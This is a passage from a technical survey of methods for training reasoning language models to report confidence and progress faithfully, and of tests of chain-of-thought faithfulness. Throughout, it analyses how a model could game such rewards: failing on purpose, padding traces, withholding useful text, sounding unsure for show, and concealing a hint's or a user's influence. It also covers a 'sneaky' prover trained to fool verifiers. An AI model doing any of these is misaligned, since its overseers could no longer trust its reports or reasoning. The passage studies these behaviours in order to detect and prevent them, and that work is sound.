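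The researchers used truncation only for testing. They removed each step together with everything after it and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. The average drop increased for all three models on all three sets of questions, by between about a third and slightly more than threefold. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, it rose from 3.47 to 4.66. Training never truncated a trace, so a model that had only learned to respond to inserted facts would not necessarily have improved on this measure.

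The comparison may exaggerate the improvement. Swaroop and colleagues compared LIFT with models they had fine-tuned on questions and final answers without reasoning, which could have taught those models to depend less on their traces. Truncation tests also have the same loophole as truncation rewards, because a model that has become worse at answering from partial text will show a larger drop.

LIFT's training examples also contain a conflict. It appends the correct answer to higher-scoring traces, even though that answer may not follow from the disrupted reasoning. This keeps accuracy up, but it also trains the model to give an answer that its text doesn't support. With no weight on the answers, Qwen3-8B's average score on GSM8K was 3.14 and its accuracy was 39.2%. At the normal weight, the score was 1.33 and accuracy was 86.7%.

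A higher score isn't always better. One example question is whether happy hardcore, an energetic dance genre, would be unusual at a funeral. Before LIFT, replacing any step of Qwen3-4B's trace left its answer unchanged. After LIFT, replacing a step with an irrelevant fact made the correct answer about 20 times less likely. The answer now depends on the trace, but an irrelevant remark can also disrupt the model's reasoning on an easy question. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is.

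*Why2Speak* tested a reward for changes in a model's behavior when the researchers disturbed its reasoning trace. The reward produced no measurable improvement in faithfulness, and did not even increase the behavior it targeted. The researchers found that the effect of disturbing a trace came mostly from the trace's format, not its content. A model can therefore earn the reward by depending on the presence of some text in the reasoning section, whatever that text says. The researchers recommend controlling for this, such as by comparing the original reasoning with filler text.

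## Training models to report confidence and progress

A model can earn progress bonuses and rewards for useful reasoning without stating how well it is doing, but other methods train it to report this partway through a trace. It can report its chance of being right or the share of the work it has done, and these can be very different. At the 20% cut of trace B, accurate reports would be about 0.9 and 20%. At the 80% cut, they would be about 0.9 and 80%. A model that is stuck may be near the end of its trace and have almost no chance of being right.

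### Squared error and honest confidence

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports confidence $q$. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong. The average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model's report, and the first term is zero only when $q = p$, so the best report is the true probability. If $p$ is 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

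The last term creates a different problem. It is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong, so a model trained on this penalty alone could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had this weakness. Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer fixes it, provided the weight $w$ on the Brier penalty is no more than 1. With an honest report, the expected reward and its slope are

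$$R(p) = p - w\,p(1-p) \qquad\qquad R'(p) = 1 - w + 2wp$$

When $w \le 1$, the slope is never negative, so a higher chance of being right never lowers the average reward. Certain failure earns 0, so no honest attempt earns less than 0 on average. With $w = 2$, an answer with a 25% chance of being right would earn −0.125 on average, so the model would earn more by failing on purpose.

The logarithmic score also favors honest reports, but it is not safe in this way. Its penalty is $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. At $p = 0.1$, the average penalty for an honest report is about 0.33, which is more than the average reward of 0.1 for correctness. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite reward for correctness removes the problem, because this penalty has no upper limit.

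### RLCR

Damani and colleagues used the Brier penalty with a weight of 1 in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. One training set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs for two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure.

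Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.37 after outcome training and 0.03 after RLCR, with accuracy of 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On mathematics, ECE was 0.26 after outcome training and 0.10 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy.

The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar questions. On six other question sets, the HotpotQA model's ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after outcome training and 0.40 before any training. When the model gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them tended to add up to more than 1, although only one could be right.

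The written analysis improved calibration much less than the reward did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they told the outcome-trained model to write one, ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. In mathematics, they found that the analyses were generic and often unconnected to particular steps of the solution, so a model can report calibrated confidence while explaining little about the source of its doubt. Brief fine-tuning on analyses from DeepSeek-R1 improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

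The Brier term also weakens the incentive to solve hard problems. A right answer scores $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. The reward therefore never favors a wrong answer, but it favors a right one only slightly when confidence is low. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer scores only 0.2 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under an outcome reward.

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler alternative. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether their own solutions were correct, and also fine-tuned them on the correct solutions. ECE fell from 0.376 to 0.108 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but rose from 0.101 to 0.297 for Qwen3-1.7B. The Llama model solved fewer than 9% of the problems, so it could greatly reduce its ECE just by becoming less confident about everything.

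### RLCM and the confidence margin

RLCR produces one confidence score, after the model has answered. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), which measures confidence at several points along the trace. At each cut $b$, they force the model to answer and use those answers to estimate correctness, $Y_b$. They train a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict $Y_b$ from the model's activations at the cut, and they keep updating it as the model changes. The probe's output is the confidence $C_b$.

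They then divide the cuts into a set $B^+$, where at least half of the forced answers are right, and a set $B^-$, where fewer than half are. The margin is the difference in average confidence:

$$R_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b\in B^+} C_b - \frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b\in B^-} C_b$$

Suppose forced answers at four cuts are right 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% of the time, and the probe's confidence is 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The margin is

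$$\frac{0.6+0.9}{2} - \frac{0.3+0.5}{2} = 0.75 - 0.40 = 0.35$$

The full reward is 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 times the margin. The reward for this trace would be 1.035 if its final answer is right.

Subtracting 0.2 from all four confidence values would leave the margin at 0.35. When a trace has both good and bad cuts, the margin rewards higher confidence at the good cuts than at the bad ones, while the probe's own training keeps the confidence values close to actual accuracy. If a trace has no good cuts or no bad cuts, the missing average counts as zero, so a trace that is wrong at every cut loses reward for high confidence, and one that is right at every cut gains reward for it. With a perfectly accurate probe, trace B would have a margin of 0.92 and trace A 0.63, so RLCM doesn't favor gradual solutions the way progressive confidence shaping does.

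The table shows accuracy and ECE for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, after training on mathematics.

| Questions | GRPO | RLCR | RLCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.1%, 0.203 | 88.8%, 0.065 | 89.1%, 0.133 |
| AMC | 79.8%, 0.045 | 76.4%, 0.111 | 78.5%, 0.070 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.6%, 0.096 | 56.8%, 0.205 | 56.0%, 0.068 |
| AIME 2024 | 47.9%, 0.108 | 47.3%, 0.243 | 49.2%, 0.061 |
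| AIME 2025 | 37.3%, 0.195 | 35.8%, 0.321 | 36.0%, 0.123 |
| GPQA Diamond | 47.6%, 0.110 | 37.6%, 0.562 | 47.9%, 0.102 |

RLCM had the lowest calibration error on four of these six sets. RLCR was better calibrated than RLCM on MATH500 and slightly more accurate on OlympiadBench, and GRPO was both more accurate and better calibrated than RLCM on AMC. On MATH500, RLCM's calibration error came entirely from underconfidence, and RLCR's came entirely from overconfidence.

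RLCM and RLCR differ in how they obtain confidence scores as well as in how they train the model. RLCR's model writes its confidence as a number, while RLCM uses a probe on the model's activations. Even after plain GRPO, a probe gave an average ECE of 0.130 on the five mathematics sets, compared with 0.189 for RLCR's written numbers, so some of RLCM's advantage comes from reading the activations. The comparison with GRPO has a similar but smaller problem, because RLCM's probe was trained throughout the run and GRPO's was trained on traces from just 80 problems.

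Wang and colleagues also compared four rewards using the same kind of probe. On AIME 2025, a Brier penalty on the final confidence gave an ECE of 0.317. Applying the penalty at several cuts reduced it to 0.171, and the margin reward gave 0.123. Most of the improvement came from supervising confidence during the trace. When they repeated the test with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ECE on AIME 2025 was 0.132 after GRPO and 0.056 after RLCM.

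With RLCM, a probe estimates confidence from the model's activations. The trace itself contains no confidence figure, and its text could sound certain even when the probe's estimate is 0.3. The results show that the activations contain usable information about correctness and that training can make it easier to extract, but not that the model will state this information when asked. Because the probe learns from forced answers, it can also give a low estimate for a trace that is unfinished but on track.

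### Matching the target to what the model knows

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, before thinking and after answering. Before thinking, the model has seen only the question, so the target is the share of its responses to that question that are right. After answering, the target is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of ten responses are right, the first target is 0.6 for all ten, while the second is 1 for the six right responses and 0 for the other four.

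The choice of target matters more for the second report, which the model makes after answering. Before thinking, the model can't know which of its attempts will succeed. If 60% of them do, reporting 0.6 minimizes the average Brier penalty whether the target is the attempt's own outcome or the group's success rate, though the group's rate gives a less noisy signal. After answering, the model may have evidence that this attempt went wrong. A group target would train it to ignore that evidence and still report roughly 0.6.

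The table compares methods on BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. CoCA-lite is a simplified version of an earlier method that reports confidence only before thinking.

| Training | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
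|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly improved on RLCR with the smaller model but barely did with the larger one. Its accuracy was about one to two points lower than with outcome training. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its results on the same problems, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. On the larger model, CoCA-lite had an ECE of only 0.023, but its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

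On unfamiliar questions, CALIBER's results were better than RLCR's but uneven. For the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, CALIBER's ECE was 0.093, compared with 0.149 for RLCR. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that this model answered correctly 5% of the time, CALIBER's ECE was 0.296, compared with 0.546 for RLCR, but CALIBER still left the model far too confident.

The researchers tested the pairing of targets by swapping them. On BigMathDigits, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated for the smaller model (0.024 against 0.028) but much worse for the larger one (0.087 against 0.022). On all three sets of unfamiliar questions, the original pairing had a lower ECE for both models. The larger model's results may partly reflect a difference in warm-up, because the swapped run apparently used 400 warm-up steps and CALIBER used 100.

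The difference between the two reports shows how much the reasoning changed the model's estimate. On unfamiliar questions, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Both changes are in the right direction, but they are small, and the model had already reported most of its final confidence before it began.

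### Confidence stuck at a few high values

Reinforcement learning can only reward reports that the model makes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) found that, before reinforcement learning, three models from different developers reported confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Most of their reports fell on a few high values, even when the answers were wrong.

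They show why training has trouble changing this. Suppose the model chooses among confidence values $c_1, \ldots, c_K$ with probabilities $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_K$. Let $u_i$ be the average reward for reporting $c_i$ and $J$ the average over all reports. The gradient on the score that determines how often the model reports $c_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If the model rarely reports a value, $\pi_i$ is small and so is the gradient toward that value. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.3 and the model reports 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the rest. The gradient toward reporting 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model reported the two values equally often, the gradient would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large. A group of eight responses also has only an 8% chance of including a report of 0.3.

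The researchers observed this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise during training, and the model kept using few distinct confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The failure was partial, since average AUROC on eight mathematics test sets was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

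Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and label each response with the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At a success rate of 0.6, right responses get a label of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average label is still 0.6. They balance the training data so that every label appears equally often. For wrong responses, they train the model only on the confidence to report, so it doesn't learn to imitate the reasoning.

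After this step, RLCR's average ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved on both measures. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered ECE too, but its AUROC on general questions was 0.61, below the original model's 0.66.

CalibSFT may label a response with a confidence of 0.3 or higher even when the model has noticed a fatal error in its answer and should report a confidence near 0. The later Brier reward can correct this. Finlay and colleagues had a related problem with CALIBER's first report, which collapsed to a handful of values unless they trained it alone for the first 100 to 400 steps.

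### Statements in the middle of a trace

RLCR, CALIBER and CalibSFT all produce reports outside the reasoning itself. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without it. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the marker pays when

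$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

The marker is therefore a confidence report with only two values. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% after training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this gain seems to come from better formatting. The share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%, and among those responses, accuracy was about 30% before training and 28.5% after.

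Guo and colleagues say the marker flags risky steps. The reward depends on whether a response contains the marker and how often, but not on where it appears, so a model could earn the same reward by writing it at the start of its response to every hard question. In practice, the first marker appeared at all stages of the response. A probe that read activations near the marker could predict wrong answers, which suggests that the marker carries some information about the model's state but does not establish that the marked step is the faulty one.

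*Think Just Enough* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) used the model's stated confidence to decide when to stop reasoning, without any training. Each time the model wrote "Wait", software paused it and made it choose one of ten confidence labels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". If it chose "Almost certain", the software closed the thinking section. For QwQ-32B, this reduced the average trace from 9,260 tokens to 7,512 over five benchmarks, while accuracy rose from 76.8% to 79.2%. Two other 32-billion-parameter models also used 19% to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of average accuracy.

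The labels are useful for stopping but not well calibrated. On AIME 2024, the model's reports clustered in the highest categories, and stopping at "Highly likely" instead of "Almost certain" lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.33 with a measure based on the model's token probabilities. Because Kim and colleagues did not train the model, it had no incentive to say "Almost certain" sooner. Training a model with this stopping rule and a penalty for each token used would create that incentive, so the training would also need to penalize wrong labels.

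### Progress bars

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained models to write how far through their reasoning they are. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for mathematics problems, divided them into segments, and inserted a percentage after each one. If the trace up to that point contains $k$ tokens and $m$ more follow, the label is

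$$\text{progress} = \frac{k}{k+m}$$

The researchers then fine-tuned three models on the labeled traces, giving the tokens of each progress marker five times the normal weight. Because the markers come at fairly regular intervals, a model can predict 40% from earlier markers of 10%, 20% and 30% without using the reasoning. To discourage this shortcut, the researchers hid earlier markers at random during some of the training runs, increasing the probability of hiding them from 0 to 0.5.

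The table gives the average absolute error on three mathematics benchmarks, where 0.1 means ten percentage points. The last column shows how much progress varies between rollouts from the same prefix.

| Model | Error without masking | Error with masking | Spread of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.292 | 0.280 | 0.065 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 0.294 | 0.295 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.231 | 0.161 | 0.027 |

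If markers are evenly spaced, a model that always outputs 50% has an average error of 0.25. By that standard, the two smaller models learned nothing useful, and Qwen3-4B learned a good deal only when trained with masking. Hiding earlier markers at test time raised the unmasked Qwen3-4B's error from 0.239 to 0.264 but slightly lowered the masked version's, which suggests that masking reduced the model's reliance on its earlier reports.

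Simple estimates based only on position also do well. Dividing the number of tokens so far by the average length of a finished trace gives an error of about 0.2 for Qwen3-4B on traces of up to 16,000 tokens. The masked model's error on traces of that length was 0.144, though it was tracking its own traces, while the simple estimates used the unmasked model's traces. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult logic puzzles, the simple estimates often beat the trained models.

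The results on those puzzles also show that a model can estimate its progress fairly well and still fail. The masked Qwen3-4B had a progress error of 0.157 on them, slightly lower than on mathematics, but solved only 1.8% of them. Its progress bar would have shown a user roughly when the answer would arrive without warning that it was very likely to be wrong.

Progress is partly unpredictable because rollouts from the same prefix vary in length. After a prefix of 2,000 tokens, one rollout might need 1,000 more and another 3,000, so progress would be 67% or 40%. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this spread by sampling eight rollouts from each of 3,000 prefixes per model. For Qwen3-4B, progress differed from the prefix's average by 0.027. They tested only the original models, and only on MATH500, so this figure isn't an exact lower limit for the trained models' error. But it is so far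 below the error of 0.161 that chance differences between rollouts can't explain most of that error.

The training also reduced Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on the three benchmarks from 62.7% to 58.1%. Fine-tuning on the same traces without progress markers reduced it to 57.6%, so the markers probably did not cause the drop.

### Progress signals in hidden states

A model's activations also contain information about its progress before it is trained to report it. *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) fitted a linear formula that predicts a token's relative position in the reasoning trace from the last layer's activations. A small neural network was no more accurate, but a network that also used activations from earlier tokens was.

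They then pushed the activations in the direction that the formula associates with being further along. On one seating problem, the altered model reached the right answer in 806 tokens, while the unaltered model was still repeating itself after 2,048. They conclude that the model uses this signal to regulate its thinking. But these activations are in the last layer, which feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word, so the change may have made words typical of late reasoning, such as "final answer", more likely, whether or not the model keeps track of its progress.

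Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained similar probes to predict which tenth of the trace a token came from. The best probe for Qwen3-4B was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 21.2% of the time on traces longer than 16,000 tokens. They caution that the probe may rely on token position and typical trace length, since the labels come from position alone.

Neither probes nor written reports were consistently more accurate. For Qwen3-4B, the masked model's reports were the most accurate on shorter traces. On longer traces, their average error was 0.194, compared with 0.137 for the best probe on the original model's activations. That comparison used only about 40 long traces, and the two methods were tested on different ones. If the result holds up, the model's activations contain information about its progress that its written percentages don't fully reflect.

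### Making a report true afterwards

A model can make its progress report more accurate by changing how much it writes afterward. Suppose it reports 50% progress at token 1,000 and finds the answer 100 tokens later. If it stops there, its true progress at the time of the report was 1,000 out of 1,100 tokens, or 91%, so the report was off by 41 percentage points. If it writes 900 more tokens of repeated checks, the report becomes exactly right. A model that reported too much progress could likewise stop early to match its report and give a worse answer.

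Fine-tuning on labeled traces doesn't directly reward a model for making its own progress reports come true, because the labels come from another model's finished traces. The model could still learn to do this by imitation. In the training data, about as much text follows a 50% marker as precedes it, so a model that has written "50%" may continue for about as long as it has already written. A researcher could test this by changing a marker from 30% to 80% and checking whether the rest of the trace gets shorter. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues did not report such a test.

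If the reward compared each report with the trace the model then wrote, reinforcement learning would encourage the model to pad the trace to match the report. Ordinary outcome training has no token penalty to discourage this. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the 900 extra tokens would lower the reward by 0.09 and remove an error of 0.41. Padding would still raise the total reward whenever the weight on progress error was above about 0.22.

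Some confidence methods apply the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Doing the same for progress would stop the reward from directly reinforcing the padding, but it would still reinforce stating a number that leads the model to write enough padding afterwards to make that number accurate. A safer target would come from rollouts by a frozen copy of the model, with the progress markers removed. The model could not change that target by padding, although the target would become outdated as the model's reasoning changed.

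A model could play the equivalent trick with confidence by reporting 0 and then deliberately failing, but the reward for correctness prevents this if the Brier weight is no more than 1. RLCM shares a weakness with the truncation rewards, because the forced answers come from the model being trained. With an accurate probe, accuracies of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 give a margin of 0.6. If the model left useful text out of the first half, reducing accuracy there to zero, the margin would rise to 0.9. That adds only 0.03 to the reward, but GRPO's normalization magnifies such a difference when every response in a group is right. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RLCM's forced answers were about as accurate as those of the best comparison method at every budget, so the model does not seem to have learned to leave out useful text.

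## Tests that tell honest self-assessment from performance

Suppose a researcher trains a model on its forced answers and its score on those answers improves. An honest model would improve, but so would one that had only learned to score well on this test. If the improvement is 95% likely in either case, it leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged. Suppose the researcher also checks a measure not used in training, which would improve 80% of the time if the model were honest and 20% of the time if it had only learned to score well on the first test. An improvement on this second measure makes the odds of honesty four times as high.

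The second measure should also have different weaknesses from the first. For example, truncation rewards and truncation tests both give higher scores to weaker early answers, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

### Prover-verifier games

Legibility research used a held-out test of this kind before most methods for training on truncated traces existed. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifier models to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that fooled it. They repeated this training over several rounds.

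They then gave the solutions to people with limited time to check them. As the provers trained, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Writing for small verifiers therefore made correct solutions easier for people to check, but it also produced errors that were harder to catch.

Legibility training can also reduce accuracy. To avoid this, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a separate translator to rewrite its solutions to be easier to check. The paper leaves testing with human readers to future work. The translator starts from a finished solution, so its text could be easy to check without revealing how certain the solver was at any point.

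### Judged and actual importance of steps

Models often write certain steps in a trace as if they were turning points. Du and colleagues tested whether a reader can identify the actual turning points. They call a step consequential if it changes the model's estimated chance of reaching its final answer by more than 0.1, based on rollouts. To avoid counting noise, they required at least 95% confidence that the change exceeded this threshold. With thinking mode off, only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps on mathematics problems qualified.

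Language models and critics trained for the purpose rated the importance of each step. Both were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.02 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Because the rollout estimates are noisy, using half of the rollouts to predict labels from the other half gave a rough ceiling on the score.

| Responses | Trained critics | Estimated ceiling |
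|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Right final answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best judge without special training, a 27-billion-parameter model, reached only about a ninth of the ceiling. The critics may have done better on wrong responses partly because the consequential step in these responses is often the one that states the final answer, which is an easy pattern to spot.

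Rollouts can also show the effect of a hint. On 100 moral dilemmas, 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's thinking-mode responses had at least one consequential step, meaning one that affected the answer. When the prompt included a hint favoring one verdict, only 15% did, and the model gave that verdict 95% of the time, up from 37% without it.

A step with no measured effect may still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that reliably evaluates a logical expression. Each calculation is needed, but none changes the rollout value, because the model would have done them all anyway. A judge's low score also doesn't prove that a trace is misleading. A step's importance depends on what else the model might have written, which the trace doesn't show.

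For a model trained on truncated traces, a narrower and more useful test would look at the steps where the model announces a discovery or an error, and compare how much rollout value changes at those steps before training with how much it changes after. If announcements become more common but the average change in value shrinks, the model has probably learned to make announcements rather than discoveries.

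### Wording and internal confidence

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how confident each step sounds with how confident the model appears to be internally. A judge model rated the decisiveness of the wording, $D$, from 0 to 1. If $C$ is the internal confidence, the score for step $s_i$ is

$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

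Three methods were used to estimate internal confidence in a reasoning step. DeepConf uses the step's token probabilities. RCC combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries uncertainty forward from earlier steps. The third method samples ten continuations from the text before the step and counts how many agree with the step.

Their most useful experiment compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The table gives RCC results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The last column averages the match across each model's range of confidence.

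| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

After fine-tuning, the models expressed hesitation and corrected themselves far more often, although their internal confidence rose slightly. The test is meant to detect this kind of performance, in which a model learns to sound unsure without becoming less confident. Prompts that encouraged models to express their confidence accurately made almost no difference to the average match between expressed and internal confidence.

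A model can score high even if its wording doesn't track its confidence from step to step. If it always writes with a decisiveness of 0.7 while its confidence varies evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the average gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. Rank correlations avoid this problem, and they were much less impressive. At the step level, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for RCC and 0.16 for resampling.

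DeepConf may do best because token probabilities partly reflect the wording. Resampling has a different weakness, since a model may have two good ways to continue, so low agreement doesn't always mean doubt.

A model's wording can match its internal confidence even when both are far too high. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered only 6.3% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly, but the average decisiveness of its wording was 0.68, fairly close to its internal confidence of 0.71 as measured by RCC.

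### Hint acknowledgement

Hint tests are useful because the researcher knows one cause of the answer and can check whether the trace discloses it. The result depends heavily on how the researcher checks for this disclosure.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three detectors to the same 10,276 traces, in which 12 models had switched to a hinted wrong answer. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of traces. Adding a panel of three judge models for traces without a matching phrase raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, used alone, found it in 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is doubtful because the rates Young gives for each type of hint average about 82%.

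The detectors disagreed most on sycophancy hints, which cited a professor's opinion. The phrase search and panel together counted 97.3% of these traces as acknowledging the hint, and Sonnet counted 53.9%. The choice of detector also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Sonnet.

Young attributes the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. A model can mention the professor's opinion in a trace and then argue for the same answer as if it had reached it independently. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the study that produced the traces, the panel and Sonnet received the same instructions, which asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Much of the gap therefore comes from phrase matches that no judge on the panel saw. The researchers did not label any traces by hand, so the comparison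 can't show which detector is most accurate. The hint results for truncation rewards, which also came from different detectors, have the same problem.

Trace length matters too. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared eight ways of altering Qwen3-4B's reasoning and found a correlation of 0.63 between average trace length and how often the model mentioned a hint. With so few methods, this is weak evidence, but it fits the drop in acknowledgement that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found at their tightest length target. A fair comparison should therefore include a control model with traces of similar length.

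Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they replaced such traces with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model, so the reasoning had mattered even though it never mentioned the hint. When they drew 16 hinted samples per question, Gemma-3-4B mentioned a professor's hint at least once about 90% of the time.

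The 90% figure can overstate how often a user would see the hint mentioned, because a user normally reads only one trace. If the chance of a mention were the same for every question, a 13% chance per trace would be enough to reach 90% over 16 attempts, since $1-0.87^{16} \approx 0.9$. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting of example questions, so brevity doesn't explain those omissions.

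### Predicting answers to changed questions

A hint test can also reward a model for blaming every answer on a hint. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, guard against this. Their simulator, a separate language model, reads a trace and predicts what the model would answer if the question changed, for example if the hint were removed. The trace has to reveal the hint's influence when there was one, and must not claim an influence when there was none. They combine the two requirements in a single score:

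$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influences detected} \times (1 - \text{share of false alarms})}$$

Training rewards traces that lead the simulator to the right prediction. When a trace fails, the model rewrites it to state the influence openly, and successful rewrites are added to the training data. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influences the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the G-mean would have risen from 0.34 to 0.92.

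In one example, a user describes eating their husband's donut and suggests that this was not a big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed, but gave reasons other than the user's view. After training, it was still sycophantic, but disclosed this in its trace. It first argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to fit the user's view.

Rewriting raised the G-mean on kinds of hint not seen in training to 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133, so a model can disclose more without writing longer traces.

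The improvement was much smaller outside this setting. For hints against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect, training raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favor. Hase and Potts separately trained on more general changes to the question, such as asking about different objects. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four question sets the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better traces. They also found that training on hints did not help with general changes, or vice versa.

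The low false-alarm rate is good evidence that the trained model distinguishes answers that a hint changed from answers that the hint left unchanged. However, if the model could generally identify what influenced its answers, it should also have improved on hints against an answer. It did not, so it seems to have learned to report only certain kinds of influence.

A researcher who uses simulation as a test should also run a simulator that sees only the answer. Otherwise a model can score better just by answering more consistently. For a model trained on truncated traces, the version of the test with general changes is more useful because it doesn't depend on a planted hint.

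### Information flow

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* replaces planted influences with measurements of how the answer depends on the question and on the trace. If $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the trace and $A$ the answer, a faithful trace should be

- sufficient, so that the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low once a reader has the trace
- complete, so that the prompt adds almost nothing once the trace is known, or $I(P;A \mid C) \approx 0$
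- necessary, so that changing the trace changes the answer.

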